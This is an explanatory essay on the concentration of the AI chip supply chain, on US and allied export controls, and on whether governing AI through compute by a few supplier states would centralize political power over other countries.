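# Does Control of AI Chips by a Few Allied States Centralize Political Power?

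## Who makes AI chips and who can stop their sale

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence by controlling computing hardware. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are high-end processors that data centers use by the thousand. The term does not include the chips in phones and home computers. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and they depend on a few others for machines, materials and software. Nearly all of these companies are in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

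Supplier states are those whose governments have legal power over those firms. Most other countries are outside states, which need advanced AI chips but have no firm in the chain whose refusal to supply would stop production. Since 2022 the United States and its allies have used this power to keep the best chipmaking machines from China. Some people who worry about dangerous AI want supplier states to use it more widely, to limit who may build very powerful systems and on what terms. Whether that would centralize political power depends partly on facts about the industry and the law.

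### One chip, from design to data center

AI chips are too complex to design by hand. A flagship processor holds 50 to 200 billion transistors, and at the 3-nanometer generation of manufacturing its layout has to satisfy more than 25,000 factory rules. Engineers rely on design software from Synopsys and Cadence, which are Californian, and Siemens EDA, the American-based arm of a German group. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the three firms' combined market share at over 85 percent, while *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026) puts the top three at 74 percent, presumably because it defines the market differently. Customers rarely switch suppliers, because the programs work in sequence and replacing one means redoing every later step. The factories also specify which checking programs a design must pass.

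The leading designer of AI chips is Nvidia, a California company that owns no chip factory. It supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, according to Akimitsu's figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimated shipments, covers four other large designers: Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei.

Chip factories use lithography, which prints a circuit with light onto a silicon disc called a wafer, one layer at a time. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML, of Veldhoven in the Netherlands, is the only company that builds EUV machines. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists sales of 535 machines of all types that year and 5,100 suppliers. One of those suppliers, the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, is the only source of ASML's optics, and longform.social quotes ASML's warning that it could not conduct its business if Zeiss failed to keep up. Germany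 therefore also has leverage over the supply chain, although the usual list of supplier states omits it.

Older lithography machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light through a film of water, still reach Chinese factories. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes how Chinese chipmakers are trying to repurpose them to replace the EUV machines that the allies withhold.

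Lithography is one of many processes in a chip factory. Other machines lay down thin films, etch them and inspect the result. By Akimitsu's figures, five firms hold 70 percent of the market for all wafer-fabrication equipment. The five largest are ASML, three American companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

Chip materials also come from a small number of suppliers. Five firms, led by Japan's Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, supply 90 percent of silicon wafers. Japanese firms such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo lead in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the printed pattern. China, however, produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors. Akimitsu notes that Beijing put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024, so the allies are not the only governments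 that can restrict supplies.

Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most AI chips. Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* (2026) puts TSMC's share of contract chipmaking at 75 percent in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6 percent for South Korea's Samsung and 5 percent for SMIC, the largest Chinese firm. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) put TSMC at 72.5 percent a quarter earlier. Both figures cover chips of every grade, so they probably understate TSMC's share of the most advanced ones. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge processors at 92 percent, but that figure comes from a 2021 study, and newer factories elsewhere may have lowered Taiwan's share since.

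A finished processor is of little use for AI without very fast memory beside it. Three firms make this high-bandwidth memory. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung had 50 percent and 33 percent of the market, and the American firm Micron had 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15, so market shares can change quickly, though this shift was within South Korea.

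Manufacturers then mount the processor and memory on a common base, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC does about 90 percent of this work, according to Akimitsu. Demand has exceeded supply, and Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, reports that TSMC has raised its monthly packaging capacity target to 125,000 wafers. The finished chip goes to a data center, most likely one owned by an American company. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

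Akimitsu measures concentration in many of these markets with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each supplier's percentage share and adds up the squares. A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud computing scores 1,410, design software 2,030, high-bandwidth memory 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV lithography 10,000.

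The index treats each firm as a separate supplier, but the political question is how many governments control the supply. SK Hynix and Samsung are both subject to South Korean law, and counting them as one supplier raises the index for the mid-2026 memory market from about 3,900 to about 7,200.

A step with one or very few suppliers is a chokepoint, because a refusal to supply there stops every later step. Akimitsu uses a standard result about costs to show why refusal can matter more than price. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's unit cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ percent. Suppose θ is one thousandth, as it might be for a trace metal in a chip. Doubling the metal's price then adds only about a tenth of a percent to the chip's cost, but cutting off the metal stops production, whatever the buyer would pay. A government at a chokepoint,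 such as the Dutch government, thus has a veto over AI chips, meaning that it can stop their production but cannot produce them itself.

### How a government stops a sale

States usually restrict chip sales through export controls, which are laws that forbid sending listed goods or technology abroad without a government license. Each supplier state has its own controls, and the American ones reach furthest beyond their country's borders.

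The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, administers US export controls on chips under the Export Administration Regulations. A seller must first determine whether American law covers the item. The bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out the tests. The seller must then determine whether the sale needs a license, which depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use.

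To find out whether a sale needs a license, the seller looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, which puts the most advanced AI chips under code 3A090 and many chipmaking machines under 3B001. The seller also checks the buyer against the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that face special restrictions. Many items under American jurisdiction need no license. If a sale does need one, the bureau can grant it, attach conditions or refuse, and the seller cannot lawfully ship the goods while the bureau decides.

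American jurisdiction covers everything inside the United States and American-made goods anywhere. It also covers some goods that foreign firms make abroad and sell from there. Controls on these foreign goods are extraterritorial, and the United States has two main grounds for imposing them.

One is a threshold for American content, which the regulations call the *de minimis* level. For most destinations, including China, American law applies to a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. For a few embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea, the threshold is 10 percent. For certain products there is no minimum, so any controlled American part brings them under American law. For example, a Dutch machine worth 60 million euros with 9 million euros' worth of controlled American parts has 15 percent American content. Under the 25 percent threshold,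 only Dutch law governs its sale to China. If the threshold were zero, American law would apply to the same sale as well.

Something very like this happened to ASML. Its NXT:1980Di, an older lithography machine, fell outside the export controls that the Dutch government announced in June 2023. Bits&Chips (2023), a Dutch trade publication, reported that the 25 percent threshold had until then kept ASML's products clear of American law, and that Washington's new rules that autumn ended the exemption for this machine. (The report treats the case as one of the foreign direct product rule, described below, but the regulations handle it as a matter of content.)

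The zero threshold applies when the buyer will use such a machine to make advanced chips, unless the country that first exported the machine has put that type on its own control list. Japan listed the relevant equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands did so in September 2024, so the zero threshold no longer covered Dutch machines of this type, and the Dutch government again decided on each sale.

The other way American law can reach a foreign-made product is the foreign direct product rule, which can apply even when none of the product's value is American. It covers an item that is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or that comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Each version of the rule applies only to certain destinations, buyers or uses. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese consultancy, counts 11 versions in force.

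An AI chip from TSMC's factories in Taiwan easily meets the production test, because its designers used American software and the factory used American machines. According to Bits&Chips, the US government used the rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, whose smartphone sales then collapsed. A later version of the rule covers AI chips specifically. Its text now applies to every destination in the world, but that wording comes from the AI Diffusion Rule, a 2025 scheme for licensing AI chips globally that the bureau has said it will not enforce.

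The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks on contract chipmakers and packaging firms. When one of them wants to export an advanced logic chip of the kind the rule describes, the regulations presume that it is an AI chip for a data center unless the firm shows otherwise. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added versions of the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking machines. A foreign machine can fall under these versions just because it contains a chip from a plant with American equipment, and few modern machines lack such a chip. The United States exempted some allies from the equipment versions. According to TIMEWELL, these versions exempt shipments from Japan, but the version for AI chips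 does not.

The bureau can also notify a single company that a given foreign-made item is covered and needs a license. It may do this orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. Foreign firms comply largely because the bureau can issue a denial order that cuts an offender off from American goods and technology, and no advanced chipmaker could run for long without those.

A firm in another supplier state must follow its own government's rules even if it has a U.S. license. A sale that both governments control therefore needs a license from each, and either can block it. The United States still has more power in this relationship, because it has written rules for Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips and has the means to make foreign firms obey them.

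### Why compute looks governable

Regulators could in principle target other inputs to AI, such as data, algorithms or skilled people. The standard account of why compute suits them better is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which argues that compute is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced through a very concentrated supply chain. Haydn Belfield, one of the paper's primary authors, had already argued with Shin-Shin Hua in Verfassungsblog's *Compute and Antitrust* (2022) that regulators can count and redistribute hardware far more easily than talent or data.

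Large clusters of AI chips are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the largest data centers cover several football fields. Satellites can find most such buildings, but they cannot show what the chips inside are computing. Sastry and colleagues also concede that an owner might hide a site underground or within another industrial plant.

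Compute is excludable because whoever has the chip can disconnect a user, and because two users cannot have the same capacity at the same moment. Anyone can copy published data and algorithms at almost no cost, so they are hard to restrict. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Compute is also quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and read their speed off a specification sheet. There is no comparable measure of how good a research team is.

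Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply chain concentration, and rate no other input "high" on any of them. These ratings are judgments, not measurements, but the contrast with algorithms and data is hard to dispute. The first three properties belong to the hardware and would largely survive if fifty countries made AI chips, though Sastry and colleagues do say that concentration strengthens all three. These properties explain why some government could control compute, but only the concentration of the supply chain explains why it would be these governments. Sastry and colleagues list the centralization of power among the risks of compute governance, and they disagree among themselves about which of the policies they describe would be desirable.

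### Two views, and what centralization means

On the dispersal view, governing AI through the chip supply chain leaves political authority spread among many states, because no single government controls the whole chain and every country still makes its own AI law.

On the legislature view, the same arrangement lets the supplier states make the rules on AI for everyone else. Governments that can withhold chips can set conditions for supplying them, and other countries have to follow those conditions even if they never agreed to them.

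Part of the quarrel is over the word "centralized". If it refers only to the number of governments that can act, the dispersal view starts well ahead. If it refers only to consent, the legislature view does. A usable definition has to take in both. Political centralization is a condition, held by degrees, in which few independent deciders make binding decisions of wide scope for people who have no part in them and no practical way out. Four questions follow from it:

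- How many deciders act independently? Five governments that can each refuse are five deciders. Five that always follow the strongest among them are closer to one.
- How much do they decide? Denying one kind of chip to one army is a narrow decision. Fixing the terms on which anyone may train a large AI model is a wide one.
- Can those who are bound leave? A country might buy from someone else, build its own chips or manage without them, at a cost that may or may not be bearable.
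- Do they have a say? That could mean a vote, a seat where the rules are written, or a right to challenge a refusal.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) applies a similar test to companies: the danger to people's rights is greatest when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, decisions are opaque and there is no effective review. The last two conditions usefully add to the question of who has a say, because a country with no vote on a licensing policy is still better off if it can learn why it was refused and contest the reasons.

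The extreme case of centralized political power is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. No higher authority limits what that agency decides, and people have no other jurisdiction to escape to. They may or may not have a say in its decisions, since Bostrom's definition covers both a democratic world government and a global dictatorship.

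## The case that authority stays dispersed

Matthew Yglesias's column *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea* (2022) was an early popular case for regulating AI through chips. Yglesias worried that careful AI companies would lose to careless ones unless a rule bound them all, and that a purely American rule would let Chinese companies win. Yet regulating everyone seemed to mean regulating the world's AI research community. ASML offered a point of control, because every factory that makes modern chips needs its EUV machines.

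Yglesias's concern was whether anyone could regulate AI worldwide, which is a separate question from how much power the regulators would gain. People who hold the dispersal view think no single government would gain very much, for several independent reasons.

### Several governments must agree

No country can make an advanced AI chip alone, because each depends on others for machines, factories or memory. The United States is the strongest member of the supply chain, but it also buys from the others, so it cannot dominate AI the way a country with the whole chain at home could.

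Belfield (2025) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that current export controls rely on the other supplier states, which take part because they share American worries about China and value the alliance. Forethought, a research organization, argued in 2026 that such allies have leverage because the United States needs them to beat China. Governments beyond the usual five are also involved. In November 2026 the United States, India and eight other countries declared that protecting critical technology supply chains was a shared endeavor, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). But India controls no chokepoint, so signing gave it at most a chance to be heard.

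One problem with this argument is that any government with a veto can block a sale, so more vetoes make the supply less reliable for outside states. Suppose that five governments each had to license a sale, and that each independently approved nine applications in ten. The buyer would get its chips 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), compared with 90 percent if only one government had to agree.

A defender of this view can answer that a state governing through chips must offer to sell them to buyers who adopt its safety rules, as well as threaten to withhold them. It can carry out the threat alone, but it needs the other suppliers to deliver the chips it promises, so it has to settle the terms with them.

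The vetoes are unequal in practice because some are much more precise than others. The Dutch government licenses chipmaking machines, but once a machine is running in Taiwan, the Dutch have little say over who buys a particular processor. To block one customer, they would have to threaten the whole factory. American rules apply to individual sales. Allies may also be afraid to use their vetoes against Washington.

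### Chip rules as ordinary regulation

Holders of the dispersal view argue that AI controls would fall on a few large firms and would not require, as critics often suppose, a world police force with access to everyone's computer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of factories to monitor at fewer than 20. Belfield thinks a registry of advanced chips could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Sastry, Belfield and their co-authors estimated that the chips to be registered were less than 1 percent of high-end chips and roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

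In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) compared chip rules with American regulation of controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. He was defending Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China control AI chips jointly. Chip factories, their customers and data centers would have to register with the government and accept inspections. Anyone reselling chips would need permission. Data centers would have to be very secure against cyberattack, and those that train AI would have to publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs.

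Makers and sellers of controlled medicines already follow similar rules. Factories and pharmacies register and undergo inspection, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors can consult. Alexander distinguishes the direct burden of a regulation from the indirect harm of enforcing it. The ban on cocaine led to police raids, street searches and drug cartels. The regulation of Xanax has had no such effects, and a month's supply costs $14. Alexander concedes that doctors and patients do put up with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. Chip factories should be easier to regulate than Xanax factories because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them.

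Alexander's rough overall estimate is that the rules would make the chip industry more annoying to work in, moving it from about the 50th percentile of American industries to about the 95th. Alexander first put the figures at the 40th and 75th, while a chip expert put them at the 20th and 95th. Alexander also points out that the Trump administration introduced several similar rules in January 2026, including identity checks on chipmakers' customers, and that few people noticed.

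Phones and home computers could stay outside the rules because they are poorly suited to training leading AI models. Plan A estimates that training one would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, linked together. Alexander admits that the rules would have substantial drawbacks. Companies could no longer train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the output of consumer hardware grew to about twice its current level, governments might also have to tax it or require designs that cannot train AI.

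Having so few sites makes both inspection and spying easy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of Plan A, argues that if business, engineering and politics all come to run through AI, a government with physical access to the data centers can see nearly everything. A Plan A co-author replied in the comments that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, and that the plan would still work with much more private computing. That may be so, but a government could later drop the privacy rules and keep its physical access.

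The comparison with medicines also leaves out who makes the rules. American voters can replace the politicians who regulate American drug companies, but the people who run or use a Brazilian data center that must meet Washington's requirements can't vote in American elections. Drug regulators also can't disable pills that a patient has already bought, whereas Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China stop the chips from working at any time. Alexander makes a good case that chip controls need not reach far into private life. That would limit what the controllers decide, but it wouldn't change how many controllers there are or who chooses them.

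### Chips for Peace

Governments that control chips could still leave AI law to each country. Cullen O'Keefe, who formerly worked at OpenAI, set out a detailed plan for this in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 program for promoting peaceful nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core of a group whose members all commit to safety regulation, benefit-sharing and nonproliferation.

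Each member state would ensure that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose ones, met common safety standards if they were developed or deployed on its territory. The standards would cover only risks of global catastrophe, such as AI that helps someone engineer a pathogen, or AI agents that people can no longer control. Evaluators would test models for specific dangerous capabilities before release. Models without those capabilities would fall outside the framework, and each state could treat them as it liked. Governments would identify frontier developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing.

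Benefit-sharing would require the states that gain most from AI to contribute to programs for other states, especially in the Global South. Recipients might choose subsidized access to AI models, help adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe wants them "in the driver's seat" in saying which benefits they would find attractive, and well represented from the start in shaping the whole package. The benefits must be generous enough to attract members, but a state must not be able to take the chips and models and then leave.

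Nonproliferation means members would work together to stop outsiders from developing or acquiring high-risk systems. They would use export controls on chips and cloud computing, security rules against model theft, and perhaps mechanisms built into exported chips. O'Keefe expects this part to resemble COCOM at first, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War.

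The commitments are meant to support one another. Shared benefits would compensate members for the costs of regulation and nonproliferation, and nonproliferation would keep outsiders from undercutting the members' safety rules. Most states willing to accept all the commitments could join. O'Keefe does not settle whether non-democracies could, but expects that the framework would be much weaker without China if China built an independent chip industry.

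Member states would negotiate standards, a central organization would publish them, and each state would put them into its own law. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards and the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations against money laundering work in a similar way. There would be no world regulator, and O'Keefe thinks nobody yet knows how to design one that states would trust to regulate their AI industries directly. The organization's experts would inspect members, and members would assess one another. Influential states such as the United States would also use intelligence, diplomacy and law enforcement, including beyond their borders. A state that failed to comply could be expelled and lose access to frontier AI hardware and software.

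Other proposals divide the work similarly. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack recommend a body that would certify countries' regulatory systems, as international organizations already do for aviation and shipping. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says that companies push for common rules when national ones diverge too far, and compares this with the aviation standards that nearly 200 nations have adopted.

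Countries are writing their own AI rules. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied places that have no developer of the most advanced models, including the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the European Union legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Schwab and colleagues observe that these governments must deal with models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax.

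A country could therefore keep its own AI law and still decide very little, because it would be applying standards it had to accept to get chips, often to models that American companies had already trained. O'Keefe's plan would partly address this, since its common standards would leave national parliaments free to decide about copyright, employment and most other matters. The weakness that Schwab and colleagues found also exists without the plan, because it comes from where the developers are. But national law would have to follow the common standard on whether a country may build a frontier system at all, which is the decision the plan is meant to control.

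O'Keefe concedes that the allies may come to want procedures that "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", but does not spell these out. The plan also works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. Governments may go easy on their own AI projects, or on companies that they see as national champions, so the states most tempted to break the rules would include those with the most power to enforce them. A state with no chip industry could lose its access to frontier AI if it were expelled, but it is hard to imagine the other members expelling the United States.

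### Compared with what?

Even someone who thinks these safeguards are weak might prefer control by five governments that need one another to the alternatives, which could concentrate power further. A world regulator would put one body above every national AI law. Alexander argues that without common regulation, if people do keep control of AI, one company will probably win the race to build it. In the milder version, the company dominates AI as Google dominates search, but it collects all the income that now goes to human labor. Its government might then share in the gains or seize the company, or the company might overthrow the government. Forethought expects that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will probably come from American companies under US jurisdiction, and gives the example of a United States that produces 99 percent of world output.

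The comparison depends on how capable AI becomes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) collects responses on this point. The writer Ramez Naam, who doubts that AI will improve explosively, calls the plan's controls "a recipe for authoritarianism" and favors third-party audits. Mowshowitz replies that Naam is comparing the controls with a world where AI advances rapidly and nothing goes seriously wrong. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks critics overlook how much superintelligence itself would concentrate power. He would agree with them if AI were sure to remain a normal technology, but he does not know whether it will.

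Even if superintelligence is coming, control of chips does not by itself prevent one state from winning. Buterin distinguishes a pause button that stops everyone's computing, including its holder's, from one that lets its holder switch off rivals and carry on. The second kind concentrates power far more. Today's export controls are closer to that kind, since the United States can refuse to sell chips to China while its own data centers keep running. The standards O'Keefe proposes in Chips for Peace would bind the United States as well, so the argument that the alternatives are worse supports his proposal better than it supports today's controls.

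Members might not stay bound, however. A commenter on the critique of Plan A argued that every plan for avoiding concentrated power has a nearly identical version that keeps power for the people carrying it out, and that they would rationally choose that version. The plan's author had already responded to a similar worry by saying that it applies to the other plans too. That is a reasonable defense of chip controls against other plans, but it gives no reason to expect chip controls to disperse power.

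Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. To the extent that this is right, the controls give supplier states less power over others, but also less ability to prevent a catastrophe.

### Dispersed among whom?

Authority is dispersed among suppliers when several governments decide independently who gets chips. This can happen without authority being dispersed among all those affected, which would require the countries and people who live with those decisions to have a share in making them.

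The index Akimitsu applies to markets gives a rough idea of the difference. If five supplier governments had equal weight and no one else had any, the score would be 2,000, which American antitrust agencies would call highly concentrated in a market. If all 193 members of the United Nations had equal weight, it would be about 52. A world regulator in which every country voted would reverse the pattern, with one decision-making body and many participants.

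Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that met international AI safeguards. Only a small group of allies would need to participate actively. Other states would then have a reason to join, "whether they initially agreed with it or not", because they would want to keep buying chips. Belfield expects critics to call this an unfair divide, as they do the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and thinks that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. Belfield replies that export controls already affect the whole world market, and that the agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to regain access to chips. That would be a real improvement for them, though they might have had no part in setting the conditions.

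Under the plan in Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), countries other than the United States and China would join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", in return for data centers, access to AI and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls even this a nice gesture that is not strictly necessary. The essay also describes the other places where companies design and make AI chips as "client states kept on very short leashes". If that is accurate, authority is not very dispersed among the suppliers either.

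O'Keefe's proposal comes closest to dispersing authority among everyone affected, since poorer countries would help shape the package from the start. But they would have little to bargain with if the core members lost interest in their views. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a sympathetic response from a Harvard law student, recommends inviting states that could become technologically independent, even if they are not fully like-minded, because excluding them might produce rival coalitions. On that reasoning, the countries least able to make their own chips have the weakest claim to an invitation.

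The suppliers would also have a motive to keep their number small. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, presumes approval for sales of AI chips within member states but not for sales of chipmaking equipment. The drafters worry that a country might join, build its own chip supply chain and then withdraw.

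## The case that supplier states would govern everyone else

The legislature view is that a small club of supplier states in effect makes law for people who never chose them. Advanced AI needs advanced chips, and a few governments decide who gets them. Those governments can attach conditions to the chips, and countries that need AI can hardly refuse, even though they had no part in setting the conditions.

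People who hold the dispersal view accept much of this, since they also want to govern AI through chips. They dispute how far the conditions would reach and whether setting terms of sale amounts to making law.

Ereli (2026) makes a recent version of this argument from outside the supplier states, in *The Compute Hierarchy*, written for the research center TRENDS in Abu Dhabi. Ereli borrows the idea of structural power from the political economist Susan Strange. A state has this power when it sets the framework in which others must act, and so shapes their choices without giving them orders. Ereli combines this with Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's account of "weaponized interdependence". Much of the world's business passes through a few hubs, such as SWIFT, the network that carries banks' payment messages. Whoever controls a hub can watch the traffic and cut someone off. Ereli thinks control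 of compute brings both powers.

Governments already attach conditions to chips. In May 2025 American firms made AI deals worth many billions of dollars with Gulf governments. Ereli describes how the deals tied chips to investment, security guarantees and political alignment. The United Arab Emirates kept out Chinese technology in exchange for Nvidia and Microsoft products, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. The short-lived AI Diffusion Rule would have set terms for most of the world at once. But the Gulf terms were mainly about China, money and security, so they show that a supplier can bargain with chips but not that it can write another country's AI law.

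Cloud computing would allow much more specific conditions. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants to rent enough computing power for a large deployment might first have to submit audit results for its model. The cloud company could restrict access at any time if it detected a violation. Sastry and colleagues want regulators, not cloud companies, to set such conditions, because the companies profit from granting access too freely. If the regulator were American, a Kenyan developer would have to follow an American rule about how to build AI, whatever Kenyan law said.

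### Where the chips are

Much of the evidence for the legislature view is about geography. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) surveyed the cloud regions (clusters of linked data centers in one area) of six large companies: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. They used the companies' websites and customer interfaces to list every region as of October 2023, and recorded which Nvidia AI chips customers could rent in each. They also interviewed ten experts from cloud companies, research and policy.

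The researchers found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Only 101, in 30 countries, offered the AI chips they were looking for. China had 27 of these and the United States had 22, together nearly as many as all other countries combined. Eight of the nine regions with the H100, then Nvidia's newest chip, were in the United States. The researchers sorted the world's countries into three groups.

| Group | Best AI chips on offer | Countries in October 2023 |
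|---|---|---|
| Compute North | H100 (2023) or A100 (2020), suited to training models | The US, China and 15 others, including Japan, Germany, India and Singapore |
| Compute South | V100 (2017), better suited to running finished models | 13, including Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Taiwan |
| Compute Desert | None | All others, from Norway and Qatar to the poorest countries |

The groups matter for governance because a state can most easily enforce its laws inside its own borders. A Compute North government could require developers to have their data and algorithms certified before training begins at a local data center, and so influence which AI systems reach the world market. A Compute South government could check the systems that companies run locally but would have less influence over how developers build them. Rich countries in the Compute Desert might use diplomacy or build their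 own facilities. Lehdonvirta and colleagues think poor ones have little prospect of influencing AI through compute.

The census is weaker evidence for the legislature view than it first appears. Export controls explain why China had no H100s, but not why most other countries had old chips too. The experts attribute this mainly to commerce. Nvidia's distribution is strongest in the United States, the first big AI developers were there, and customers elsewhere can usually train models in American data centers with little loss of performance. Chips for running models spread more widely because users notice delays when the server is far away.

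Hosting chips is also different from controlling their supply. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's AI chips, yet the census puts it in the Compute South because its one cloud region with AI chips offered only the V100. India is in the Compute North but controls no chokepoint. A map of the governments that could stop production would look quite different and include far fewer countries.

The Oxford team repeated the census in 2025 with nine providers, adding three European ones. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they counted 225 cloud regions, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries (32 according to The Decoder), and 24 of the countries had hardware for training. Brazil was the only South American country with AI chips, and South Africa the only African one. The first census had also found older chips in Argentina, Chile and Peru, so the two counts probably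 defined AI chips differently and shouldn't be read as a trend. Lehdonvirta compared countries that produce computing power to oil producers, which have had an outsized influence on world affairs because they control a critical resource.

Both censuses record which chips a region offers but not how many. The OECD, which worked with the Oxford team on the method, acknowledges this limit in *The geography of AI compute*. The OECD has since automated the count, but cloud companies still do not disclose quantities, according to *AI compute*, its account of the new method. Estimates of quantity make the distribution look more lopsided. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Epoch AI figures that put the United States' share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at about three quarters and China's at about 15 percent.

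A country that does get a data center may not control it. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions with AI chips in the 2025 census, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used public sources on 193 countries to identify 775 existing or planned data center projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by investment value, which the paper used as a stand-in for computing power. Among projects that reported a use for AI, the American share by value was 56 percent. Domestic companies operated 11 percent of all projects by value.

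The operator's nationality matters because international law lets a state regulate its own companies' conduct abroad as well as activity on its territory. Washington might therefore have some control over a data center in Chile both by licensing the chips and by regulating the American company that runs the building. It could use the second method even after the chips are delivered. These estimates are rough, because Richardson and colleagues could not identify any operator for 53 percent of the projects, and public information on Chinese projects is poor. A company might also disobey the state that has legal authority over it if the host country orders it to do the opposite.

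### Who sits at the table

The charge that outside states have no part in the rules usually rests on a count in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The advisory body, a group of experts convened by the UN secretary-general, checked which of the 193 UN member states had endorsed each of seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN: the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, declarations from the Global Partnership on AI and the G7, and the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits on AI safety.

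Seven countries were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 countries were party to none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, one of 23 in Eastern Europe, and none of the 29 in the group of Western European and similar states. According to a UN press release quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, most people could have AI's effects imposed on them "without their having any say in the decisions for doing so".

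The choice of initiatives accounts for part of this result. Since one of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers, only the G7 countries could have been party to all of them. The advisory body also left out regional initiatives, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, in which poorer countries took part. The initiatives it counted were largely statements of principle, not terms for selling chips. The count is evidence that a familiar group of rich countries dominates discussion of AI rules, but not that this group already governs the others. It does suggest which countries would be involved if chip suppliers began to write conditions.

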